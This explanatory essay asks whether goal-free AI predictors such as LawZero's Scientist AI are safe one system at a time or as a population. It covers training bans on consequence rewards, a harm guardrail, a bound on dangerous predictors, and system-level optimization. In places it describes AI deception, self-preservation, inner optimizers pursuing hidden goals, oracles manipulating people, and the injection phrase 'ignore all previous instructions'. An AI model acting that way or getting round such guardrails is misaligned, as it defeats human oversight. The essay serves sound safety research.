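# Is goal-free AI safe one system at a time or only as a population?

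## What a goal-free predictor is, and what a safety case can be about

A goal-free predictor is an AI system that is trained only to estimate how probable statements are and has no preference about what happens. Some AI safety researchers want to build very capable predictors of this kind as an alternative to AI agents. They reason that a system without goals has no reason to scheme or seek power. Their most developed argument is about a single system, and its implications for many systems are less clear.

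Suppose a regional bank buys a model that estimates the probability that a small firm will fail to repay its loan within a year, and rejects every firm that scores above 10 percent. If the model is wrong about a bakery, this does little damage, because the bakery can borrow from another lender. Now suppose every lender in the country does the same with the same model. The bakery scores 12 percent everywhere, nobody will refinance its old loan, and it closes. The forecast has come true partly because every lender acted on it, and the closure goes into the data for the next version of the model. The two cases differ only in how many lenders act on the forecast. The model's weights and the bakery's accounts are the same in both, and the model has no goal concerning who gets a loan.

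### Predicting an agent and being one

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) defines agents as things that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It introduced Scientist AI, a design for a goal-free predictor that explains data and answers questions with probabilities. On June 3, 2025, lead author Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, announced LawZero, a nonprofit to pursue the approach (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero began with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he was responding to evidence that leading AI models were showing deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation.

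All of this depends on the distinction between predicting what an agent would do and being an agent. At the launch, Bengio likened Scientist AI to a psychologist, and the comparison is fair because a psychologist can predict what a manipulative person will do next without manipulating anybody. In the 2025 design, the system takes a question with its context, X, and a candidate answer, Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Suppose X is "an AI agent has learned that its operators will replace it tomorrow" and Y is "the agent tries to copy itself to another server". To estimate the probability well, the predictor has to represent the agent's goal and the plans that would serve it, but it does not have to share the goal.

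*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out LawZero's safety case for such a system. It contrasts honest prediction of agents and consequences with the behaviour of an agent that makes predictions, possibly dishonest ones, to influence outcomes. The paper uses "honest" in a technical sense, meaning that the effects of an answer play no part in determining it. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are thin or its starting assumptions are bad.

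The contrast matters most when a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, voters may read an election forecast before they vote. A forecaster that wanted one candidate to win could skew the number to help that candidate, and one that only wanted to be proved right could choose a number that would come true because it was published. A goal-free predictor should do neither, but several numbers might each come true if published, and something has to choose among them. In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold makes that choice, using criteria that people can audit. The scaffold is the explicit program around the predictor that decides which questions to ask it and what to do with the answers.

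Today's language models are hard to classify as goal-free or not. In their first stage of training they learn to model the distribution of human text, which the 2025 paper does not count as having goals. But if such a model is given a prompt that describes a goal, text sampled from it is roughly what a person with that goal would have written. If that text is then run as commands, the resulting system behaves like an agent, because the model learned from people, who are agents.

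Scientist AI's remedy begins with the training data, which developers would rewrite so that most sentences become records of who claimed what. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of Ptolemy: it is true that he wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though the claim itself is false. The predictor would estimate separately whether each claim is true. It would learn from human writing by explaining it, and would be less likely to imitate it. The 2026 safety case lists requirements for the rewriting step but gives no finished algorithm, so how well this works in practice remains an open question.

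### Intelligence, affordances and goals

Why should removing goals be enough? The 2025 paper's answer is that dangerous agency stands on three pillars, each a matter of degree.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. A system's affordances are the actions it can take in the world. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Bengio and colleagues give the extreme case of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but has no affordances.

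Goal-directedness is harder to pin down. The 2025 definition is that a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry: it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. The authors also give a less obvious pair, two classifiers that differ only in how their developers score them, and a little arithmetic brings out the point. Suppose 10 in every 100 firms default. Standard training (by "log likelihood") charges the classifier −log *p* when a firm defaults and −log(1 − *p*) when it does not, where *p* is the probability of default it gave. The average charge is

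−0.1 log *p* − 0.9 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.1, the true frequency. Now let the developers count defaults double. The first coefficient becomes 0.2, and the lowest charge moves to *p* = 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The best thing for the second classifier to report is no longer what the data show. On the authors' account the second classifier has a preference and the first does not, although nobody would call either of them a schemer.

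The claim built on these definitions is that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the danger of escaping human control. Bengio and colleagues conclude that eliminating any one of them would mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". In the 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues are a little more careful, and call it a starting point that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risks. They argue that a clever system with strong goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and that one with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction.

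This argument rests on definitions and plausible cases, and nobody has proved it. It also covers only loss of control to an AI, which is just one kind of harm. For example, the bakery closed even though the lending model had no particular direction.

Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence and restrict the other two pillars of agency, goal-directedness and affordances. The design targets both because agency comes in degrees and a safety measure may fail.

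The predictor's only affordance is to report a probability, and the design is also meant to leave it no freedom over which probability to report. Each question is supposed to have a single correct answer given the data and the system's prior assumptions, and training drives the predictor towards that answer. A predictor that reached this optimum could not choose a different number because of the effects it would have. The 2025 paper acknowledges that real networks only approximate the optimum, so some freedom remains and the developers have to deal with the error.

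The training process is meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. Its central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training never favours a predictor because of what its deployed answers would cause. That excludes reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions and changes it to earn more reward. The design also gives the predictor no memory between questions, on the view that pursuing a goal requires keeping track of it. Bengio summarised the idea on the 80,000 Hours podcast by saying that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". The supporting formal guarantee bounds the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor.

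I think the restriction on affordances is the less secure of the two, because the paper itself acknowledges that even an AI confined to an isolated computer has some affordances through its interaction with human operators. A system's effects also depend on how many people act on its output. The same system, with no change to its design, has no effect if nobody reads its probabilities and a large effect if ten thousand loan officers follow them.

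People can also put the missing pillars back. A user could ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, do that, feed in the result, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and accept that it would produce an agent. Their technical defence is a guardrail that withholds an answer when releasing it is predicted to raise the probability of a specified harm too much. A second instance of Scientist AI could make this prediction. They add that technical measures will not be enough without law and regulation.

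### What a safety case covers

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and high-rise builders have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks for advanced models.

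Feakins and colleagues follow this older tradition in defining a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". An engineer starts by drawing a boundary around the system and describing its surroundings, and only then lists the hazards. Hazards outside the boundary tend to be left off the list. If the system is the lending model, the hazards are things like bad calibration or a hidden goal. Widening the system to the credit market adds the hazard that every lender refuses the same firm in the same week, which nobody could find by inspecting the model alone. By the same definition, a safety case for one bank's use of the model does not automatically carry over to its use by all banks, because the operating environment has changed.

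Feakins and colleagues also think AI developers too often argue that a model is safe because tests at release found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. They argue that a proper safety case runs from the first design to the day the system goes out of service. They also object to splitting the case into pieces, such as a separate one for the first stage of training, because the stages affect one another. They are writing about how developers assure individual models, but the same approach would suit a predictor that goes through many versions, each learning from a world that earlier versions helped to shape.

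LawZero's safety case is explicitly narrow. Bengio and colleagues address one component, the predictor, and one danger, that the predictor itself becomes misaligned. They exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents that others might build on top of the predictor. The guarantee is "stated for a single Predictor", and they leave to future work whether it holds when several predictors interact. They note that even with one predictor, many individually acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect over a whole deployment. Their argument requires the total to stay within a limit, and they say that someone must check or assume this for the particular harm and deployment.

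A narrow case is reasonable, since engineers routinely write component-level arguments as parts of a larger one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls it a formal case resting on assumptions and mentions experiments that would test them. By the nuclear industry's standards, the paper provides the argument half of a safety case, with much of the evidence still to come. Bengio doesn't assume that making one component safe is enough to make the world safe. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he warns that people could still use very powerful AIs against each other even if alignment were solved.

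### From one predictor to a population

Four changes turn one system into a population, and the lending example contains all of them.

1. **More copies.** An error that would have cost one bank one customer now reaches every applicant of the same kind at once.
2. **Retraining on a changed world.** The bakery's closure becomes a data point, and the next version learns that firms like it tend to fail.
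3. **Selection by results.** Banks drop the vendors whose forecasts lost them money and renew the contracts of the rest, without necessarily knowing why the survivors did well. A repeated process of this sort, in which people keep, copy or buy some predictors because of their results, is a selection loop.
4. **Use by competing institutions.** A bank that distrusts the forecast and lends to the bakery anyway is left with a loan that no other bank will refinance, so it has a reason to follow a number it does not believe.

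None of the four requires anyone to put a goal into the model. LawZero's researchers recognize the worry in general terms. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues point to the influence of recommendation algorithms on public debate, and to the lesson from ecology that rapid disturbances to an interconnected environment can be catastrophic even when each change looks minor.

In the single-system framing, we judge safety by the properties of one trained system and its direct outputs. In the population-level framing, we judge it by what all copies, versions, users and institutions do together over time.

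The single-system position is that people can lose control only to an AI that steers towards outcomes, and that a predictor has no outcome to steer towards if its training never rewards the effects of its answers. On this view, people can still do harm in how they deploy such a predictor, but that harm should be addressed with guardrails, access rules and law, and does not count against the predictor itself.

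The population-level position is that copying, retraining, selection and competition can together produce system-level optimization, in which a whole system reliably moves towards certain outcomes despite disturbances, even if no part of it aims for them. On this view, a safety case must cover the whole system, and a guarantee about one predictor is at most one premise in it.

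## The case for one predictor: no goal is trained in

A predictor without goals must not acquire any in training. Bengio and colleagues therefore begin their safety case with a design that removes imitation of human text and rewards for answers that evaluators like. They then use probability theory to ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

### Records of claims and records of facts

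Suppose the owner of the bakery writes to her bank, "We will repay the loan on time." The developers of Scientist AI would store this, like Ptolemy's claim about the Sun, as a record that she wrote it to the bank on 3 March. Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act, and it includes the source, venue and date. They would store only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements as plain facts, and treat everything else as a communication act by default.

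A predictor that learned only what people tend to write would be of little use. The design therefore includes an Explainer, a trained model that proposes statements that might account for a record. When a record shows that somebody claimed X, the Explainer's proposals must include "X is true", and the predictor must give that statement a probability. Even if the data never reveal whether X is true, training adjusts this probability because it affects how well the predictor accounts for its other records.

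The paper's example is the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The better explanation for this statement, which Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, is that the people who make it form a group that shares a false belief. If a predictor instead supposed the statement was true, it would explain almost everything else in its data badly.

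Users can then ask either what a banker would say about the bakery or whether the bakery will repay. The second kind of question is the one that matters, but the training data contain few plain facts about bakeries. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the proofs and program outputs are mainly there to teach the system how to express a fact. The system then has to apply the same form to psychology or politics, where nearly all the records are communication acts.

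Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that a network would manage this. They suggest testing the assumption with pairs of questions that differ only in form, and with paraphrases and translations. Bengio expects that a network that failed would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would at least be cautious. The failure would be harder to notice if the network confidently answered factual questions with whatever people usually say.

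### One right answer to each question

Training steers the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible explanation of the world before any data come in. It then shifts probability towards the explanations that fit the data better, and the result is the posterior.

The bakery's letter shows how this works. Suppose 10 percent of such firms default. Suppose also that 90 percent of the firms that will repay write a reassuring letter, and so do 60 percent of those that will default. After the letter, the probability that the bakery defaults is

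(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07.

The letter lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 7. The calculation does not use what the bank will do with the number or whether the owner will like it.

Scientist AI is supposed to do the same over an enormous set of statements, with a prior that favours causal explanations with short descriptions. Its training minimises a loss, which measures how far the predictor's answers are from the posterior. The loss is zero only if the predictor gives the posterior's probability for every question. No real network will reach zero loss, because exact Bayesian calculation on this scale is intractable, so the safety argument has to cover predictors that are somewhat wrong.

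*by not desiring*, a related paper on the website of co-author Oliver Richardson, compares this ideal to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple to the ground the same way whether the person sleeping under the tree is good or bad.

### The ban on rewarding consequences

Developers could choose a good target and still undermine it by the way they train towards it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose, and then throw the game. Similarly, training that rewards a system for correct predictions about the future also rewards it for making those predictions come true.

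Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier thinking about AI "oracles" ran into this problem because researchers assumed they would have to train an oracle by reinforcement learning. A system rewarded for all its future accuracy could gain by misleading people now to get more computing power later. It could also gain by making the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by killing everyone.

Requirement 3.36 of the safety case is meant to close this route. It bans any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The ban applies to the loss, the rule that updates the network, and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep.

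Developers can easily break the rule about saved versions without noticing. Suppose a bank trains five versions of its lending model, uses each in a different region for a year, and keeps the one with the lowest error. If that version had the lowest error because its forecasts caused the defaults they predicted, the bank has selected it for causing defaults, even without using reinforcement learning. Under Requirement 3.36, developers have to choose between versions using measures computed from the fixed training data.

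The predictor may still learn to predict consequences. A user can ask what would happen to the bakery if the system published a 12 percent chance of default. The design treats the published number as an intervention, meaning a value set from outside the model. The predictor can work out the number's effects, but it is not corrected based on them. If people later observe what happened, they can add it as an ordinary record to a new dataset for a new training run.

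Requirement 3.36 is a rule about the training code. Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry under relabellings that swap some possible futures but keep the past and all the prior probabilities the same. A predictor is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling changes its answers, and a training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike.

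They prove that the posterior has this property. The posterior is a ratio of prior probabilities, and a relabelling changes neither those probabilities nor the data, so the posterior stays the same. They require the property only of the training process, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors. They concede that the property would be difficult to test from the outside, and that the exact relationship between the symmetry and the ban in Requirement 3.36 needs more work.

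### The random-walk example

The paper illustrates the symmetry with a marker on a number line. At each tick the marker moves one step left or right, and the predictor forecasts the probability that it will move right. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-fulfilling. For example, if the forecast is 0.6, the marker moves right with probability 0.6. A predictor with a hidden aim could therefore steer the marker by choosing forecasts in that range, and every forecast would still be accurate.

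Now swap left and right. The example assumes that the prior treats this world and its mirror image alike. A consequence-invariant predictor must then give a step to the right from position *z* the same probability as a step to the left from −*z*. Let *b*(*z*) be the amount by which the forecast of a step to the right exceeds one half. The condition is

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), and therefore *b*(0) = 0.

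To steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, the predictor must push right whenever the marker is below 5, so *b*(3) and *b*(−3) must both be positive. But the condition gives them opposite signs, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer to +5 from every starting point.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, the symmetry does not protect against steering towards a target that stays in place when left and right are swapped. For example, a predictor that always pushes the marker back towards 0 satisfies the condition. Second, the protection depends on how many symmetries turn the harmful outcome into separate alternatives that the predictor's query language can express. They call this "a critical caveat" and do not analyse it.

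Even in this example, the condition allows a predictor to push the marker further from 0 on whichever side the marker is already. Such a predictor treats left and right equally but makes the middle unlikely.

In a second version of the example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position is special, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot favour any of them. Real harms seldom have this symmetry; for a bank run, it is hard to name a counterpart with the same past and prior probability.

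### The guardrail and its two thresholds

Consequence-invariance concerns training. After training, the scaffold does look at consequences, openly and by a fixed rule. People first describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how probable H is if it releases the answer and how probable H is if it does not. It then computes

added risk = log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it,

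and counts a negative result as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns the symbol "noprediction".

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to the harm. LawZero gives no figure for the chance of harm without the answer, but suppose it is 1 percent. Releasing the answer would then raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42 and an added risk of about 3.7. If α were 0.1, an answer could raise the odds by at most about 10 percent, so the scaffold would withhold this one.

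Because the limit is measured in log-odds, the largest change it allows for a rare event is roughly proportional to the event's probability. With α at 0.1, an answer could raise the probability of a catastrophe from 10 in a million to about 11 in a million, or the probability of a more likely harm from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent.

The second threshold, A_safe, limits how much all the answers released during a deployment may together raise the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers. People have to choose its value, because it represents how much risk they will accept. The total can exceed A_safe even if every answer stays below α. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its deployment behind the guardrail exceeds A_safe.

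The same network produces both the answers and the estimates of harm, so the guardrail is only as reliable as the predictor. For example, a predictor could let a harmful plan through by underestimating the risk of each step. The rest of the safety argument is about how likely training is to produce a predictor that does this consistently.

The definition of "dangerous" measures risk by the posterior, the best judgement the data support, so it does not count a hazard for which the data give no evidence. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues accept that a deployment where withholding one carries risk, as it might with a doctor in an emergency, would need separate analysis.

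Somebody also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues think that a definition an optimizer couldn't exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it is used only in the guardrail and the analysis, and no system is trained to get around it. If the wording of H is ambiguous, the predictor should give some weight to the more worrying reading, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

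### The bound on dangerous predictors

Two runs of the same training process produce different predictors, because the network starts with random weights and is trained on the data in a random order. Theorem 5.26 gives an upper bound on the probability that a run has produced a dangerous predictor.

To state the theorem, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they may be wrong about different things.

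- R_shell describes networks before training. In each band, some fraction of the randomly initialised networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
- C_bad describes the effect of training. It is the largest factor by which training may increase the dangerous fraction within any band, at any step.

The derivation starts by splitting the probability of a dangerous predictor at training step *t* according to the band, *B*, that the predictor is in:

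P(dangerous at *t*) = Σ P(*B* at *t*) × P(dangerous at *t*, given *B*).

By the definition of C_bad, the last factor is at most C_bad times the dangerous fraction of that band at the start. By the definition of R_shell, the fraction at the start is at most R_shell. So

P(dangerous at *t*) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P(*B* at *t*) = C_bad × R_shell,

because the probabilities of being in the various bands add up to 1.

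Suppose there are only two bands. In the first, 1 in a billion random networks is dangerous, and in the second, 4 in a billion are. Then R_shell is 4 in a billion. If training can multiply these fractions by at most 50, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 200 in a billion, or 1 in 5 million.

The derivation is short because the assumptions already contain most of the result, and Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once its main assumption is granted. The theorem's advantage is that it holds at every step of training. An appendix gives a simpler result that does not need C_bad. It shows that with enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and its deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. But that result applies only in the limit, and a developer has to stop training at some point.

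Nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. R_shell includes the fraction of dangerous networks among random networks that happen to be excellent predictors, and drawing weights at random will never produce an excellent predictor. Lowering A_safe to demand more safety does not necessarily help, because it makes more predictors count as dangerous and may raise R_shell. The case therefore depends on the arguments that both quantities are small.

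### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. If one slightly wrong answer were enough to cause a disaster, dangerous predictors would not be rare and the argument would fail.

The paper's example is a predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Let H be severe harm to 100 users who were healthy when they started. To cause H, the chatbot would have to make each user gradually more vulnerable, and the predictor would have to misjudge the dangerous messages as safe. Suppose there are 100 dangerous messages per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

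Bengio and colleagues call this number illustrative and do not claim that the errors are independent. They develop the idea more carefully in an appendix, using the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A predictor's errors can be pictured as an arrow of fixed length in a space with one dimension for each kind of question. If the space has 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for the harm, and the arrow points in a random direction, then on average 1 percent of its squared length lies in those 100. By the formula in the appendix, the chance that at least 10 percent lies there is below 1 in 10³¹³.

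The general bound in the appendix, for one band, has the form

P(dangerous) ≤ exp(*K* + *K*_μ + log *N* − *d*Ψ).

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, and Ψ measures how unusual the harmful pattern is per dimension. *N* is the number of patterns that would cause the harm. *K*_μ measures how far the random starting weights favour those patterns, and *K* measures how far training might favour them by accident. The bound is tiny if *d*Ψ is much larger than the other terms. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be, because a predictor can answer an astronomical number of questions, while any one harm depends on its answers to relatively few of them.

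But a network answers every question with the same weights, so its errors are not independent. A network that has learned to treat a cheerful tone as a sign of good mental health might misjudge all 10,000 messages for this one reason. If 1 in 1,000 networks in a band had this flaw and it was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 1 in 1,000, and the number with 20,000 zeros would be irrelevant.

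Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the large exponent can collapse if the errors that matter for harm line up with directions in which the loss hardly changes. Their design offers some protection because it requires a fixed share of the training questions to concern harm. A broad flaw would raise the loss on those questions, and training would tend to correct it. A narrower flaw could still affect many related answers while barely raising the average loss. How common such flaws are in real networks has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the geometry.

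Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a simpler version of the argument: "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" Such a network can do little evil, mostly because it has not learned anything. The theorem requires dangerous networks to be rare among those that predict well, which is a stronger claim, as the paper states explicitly.

### Why training should not seek them out

Rarity alone would not be enough, because optimization is good at finding rare things. A thief who guesses a 20-digit code at random will almost certainly never open the safe, but if the lock clicks whenever he gets a digit right, he needs at most 200 tries.

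A training signal that depends on consequences indicates when the optimizer is getting closer to a predictor that brings about a particular outcome. Requirement 3.36 removes that signal. This makes consequence-invariance the main reason to expect C_bad to be small, although the theorem's proof does not use it.

Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident. For example, they might lie in flatter regions of the loss, where the optimizer might tend to settle. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a coincidence would have to carry a lot of information about a very specific set of errors, and that nothing in the design supplies that information. To check this, they propose comparing predictors with about the same loss to see whether anything the optimizer responds to, such as gradients or curvature, predicts which of them look dangerous. They also suggest that adding random noise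 to training might weaken accidental preferences, but this needs study.

This part of the case is more convincing than the argument from rarity because it does not require estimating how many dangerous predictors there are, and it identifies a real difference from reinforcement learning, which supplies a reward signal by design. But it assumes that developers always obey the ban, including when they informally decide which version to keep.

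### The inner-optimizer objection

Training might produce a network that contains an optimizer with its own goal, even though nobody rewarded that goal. AI safety researchers call this an inner optimizer. This worry predates LawZero's paper. One commenter on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that its examples start with an advanced agent trapped in a box, whereas developers make predictors by fitting models to past observations. The response is that the fitting may itself produce an agent, because the model that predicts best is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. Such systems, the argument goes, are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

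Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors does not matter. At zero loss, the predictor equals the posterior, so an inner optimizer has nothing left to change. Above zero loss, it can cause the harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and they have already argued that such patterns are rare and that training does not favour them. An inner optimizer would gain nothing in training by manipulating future data, because the current run uses a fixed dataset.

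Bengio and colleagues add that the Explainer would make a hidden goal harder to conceal, because it states its reasons in sentences and the predictor has to give each sentence a probability. An auditor can read any reasons that mention a scheming agent, while reasons that leave it out should fail to support the conclusion, an inconsistency that training penalises. They admit that this is only a partial answer, because a network may contain beliefs that it never puts into words. The problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, called eliciting latent knowledge, remains open.

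This reply has the same weakness as the argument from rarity. An inner optimizer would make thousands of errors fit together, since they would all serve one goal. The reply therefore depends on how many accurate networks contain a harmful optimizer, which nobody knows. Such a network could also answer almost every question correctly and deviate on only a few, with little effect on its average loss. It would have no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder, but the content of a question might reveal that it came from a real user.

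So the safety case gives good reasons to think that training would not reward an inner optimizer for having a harmful goal, but it does not show that the chance of getting one with such a goal is astronomically small.

### Experiments so far

The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes a test that could prove the argument wrong. Researchers would train many predictors independently, group those with similar losses, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search could have missed them.

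Bengio described LawZero's plans to 80,000 Hours before the paper came out. The team wants to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It also wants to take a larger existing model and continue its training with the new objective and the rewritten data. That is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee would be lost because it requires training from scratch. He hopes to see deception fall steadily as the extra training goes on.

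The researchers also have to show that the models do not become less capable, which has been hard to measure. Bengio said that most of the open-weight models they tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little extra training of any kind. He suspects that the developers had fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. If so, an ordinary model's score may overstate its ability, making a fair comparison difficult.

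LawZero has more money for this work after securing 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It plans to spend the money on researchers and computing infrastructure, among other things. Results from small models could show whether the design makes answers more honest, but they would be weaker evidence about R_shell in a very capable predictor, where the safety case requires it to be small.

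### What the case excludes

The safety case covers only misalignment in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues leave out these dangers:

- **Honest mistakes.** Besides uncoordinated errors, the case leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to recognise the hazards that matter.
- **Misuse.** Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody could simply remove the guardrail. He also said that a small group using AI to take power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to avoid the latter.
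- **Attacks.** The case assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior in order to steer the result, and it does not cover questions designed to fool the system. The design may help with some of these. For instance, it would record "ignore all previous instructions" as something that somebody wrote, and would have no reason to obey it.
- **Agentic scaffolds.** LawZero wants to build agents on top of the predictor with similar guarantees, and Bengio has said that the same mathematics can be extended to them. The published theorem does not cover them.
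- **Several interacting predictors.** The theorem concerns one predictor from one training process, deployed behind one guardrail, and does not cover several that interact.

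## The case for looking at the population: optimization without a goal in any part

LawZero's theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that one training run produces a dangerous predictor. Someone who takes the population-level view can accept the theorem and still worry that many systems together will push the world towards an outcome that none of them aims at. Proofs about each system separately would not reveal this effect. Stating the worry precisely requires a definition of optimization that does not mention aims.

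### A definition that needs no mind

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction. The system keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two by improving a guess, *x*. It minimises (*x*² − 2)², and at each step it subtracts 0.001 times the slope, which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). At a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If somebody overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next guess is 2.916. The program is already moving back towards 1.414 and will finish there as if nobody had interfered. Billiard balls, by contrast, don't correct for a disturbance, so if somebody nudges one while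 they are all moving, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

Flint looks at the whole system because the part that optimizes often can't be separated from the part being optimized. A tree keeps growing after a gardener cuts off a branch, but no single part of the tree controls this growth. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, asks whether a liver is an optimizer for making money, since a person without a liver would earn no money. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system and that the liver is a necessary part of it. He thinks there is no answer to whether the liver itself is an optimizer.

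A goal-free predictor in a lending market could be in the liver's position. Auditors could confirm that it has no goal and still learn nothing about where the market is heading.

Flint's definition also gives system-level optimization an exact meaning. Draw a boundary around the whole system, including the people and institutions in it. The system optimizes towards a set of outcomes *T* if there is a much larger set of starting points *B* such that:

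- from any point in *B*, the system reaches *T* within a stated time;
- it still reaches *T* after any disturbance from a stated list.

Neither condition refers to what any part wants. Anyone who claims that a market is optimizing has to say what *T* is and which disturbances the market would overcome, and observers can check both. Flint suggests adding the time limit because every physical system eventually runs down.

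Optimizing systems also differ in how easily somebody could redirect them. Changing a few memory registers in a robot carrying a vase can give the vase a new destination, while no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different valley. If every bank in a lending market applies the same 10 percent cut-off, a regulator might redirect the market fairly easily by changing the cut-off.

A reviewer commenting under Flint's essay objects that the definition is too broad to pick out the danger AI poses. By this definition, bacteria optimize for infection and runaway global warming optimizes for heat. The reviewer thinks an agent also has to learn, so that it can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Flint's example of an optimizing system that is not an agent is a tree, and the reviewer asks for an AI example.

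The definition's breadth mostly helps the population-level case, because a process can do great damage without learning anything, as a pandemic does. But the objection does limit what we can infer from the definition. If a lending market reliably drives certain firms out of business, we cannot conclude that it would also get around a new regulation, as a scheming agent might.

### Natural selection and markets

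Natural selection fits the definition. Suppose a technician puts bacteria in a flask with enough antibiotic to slow all but the one in a million that are resistant. After enough generations, nearly all the bacteria are resistant. If the technician removes nine-tenths of the resistant ones halfway through, the rest multiply and the population reaches the same state a little later, even though no bacterium represents resistance as an outcome or prefers it.

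A market for bread is another example. If the price is so high that loaves go stale on the shelf, bakers cut it, and if queues form, they raise it. If one bakery burns down, the others bake more. The price returns to roughly the level at which people buy what the bakers produce, although no baker aims for this.

However, the bakers do have the goal of earning a living, and without it the price would stop adjusting. So "without a goal in any part" is literally true of the flask, but in the bread market it is only true that no baker aims for the outcome the whole market moves towards.

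Goal-free predictors would enter a world where, as in the bread market, people and firms have goals of their own. A bank that replaces its credit analysts with a model removes the analysts' goals from the lending market but leaves those of its shareholders, managers and borrowers. Any argument about populations of AI systems may therefore still apply to pure predictors if people and firms can supply the goals it depends on.

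### Competition as a control loop

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to play out no matter which agents carry them out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group keeps going and she catches up. The people at the front and back may swap places without changing where everyone ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped Critch with the concept, adds that such processes are easier to explain by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by particular firms.

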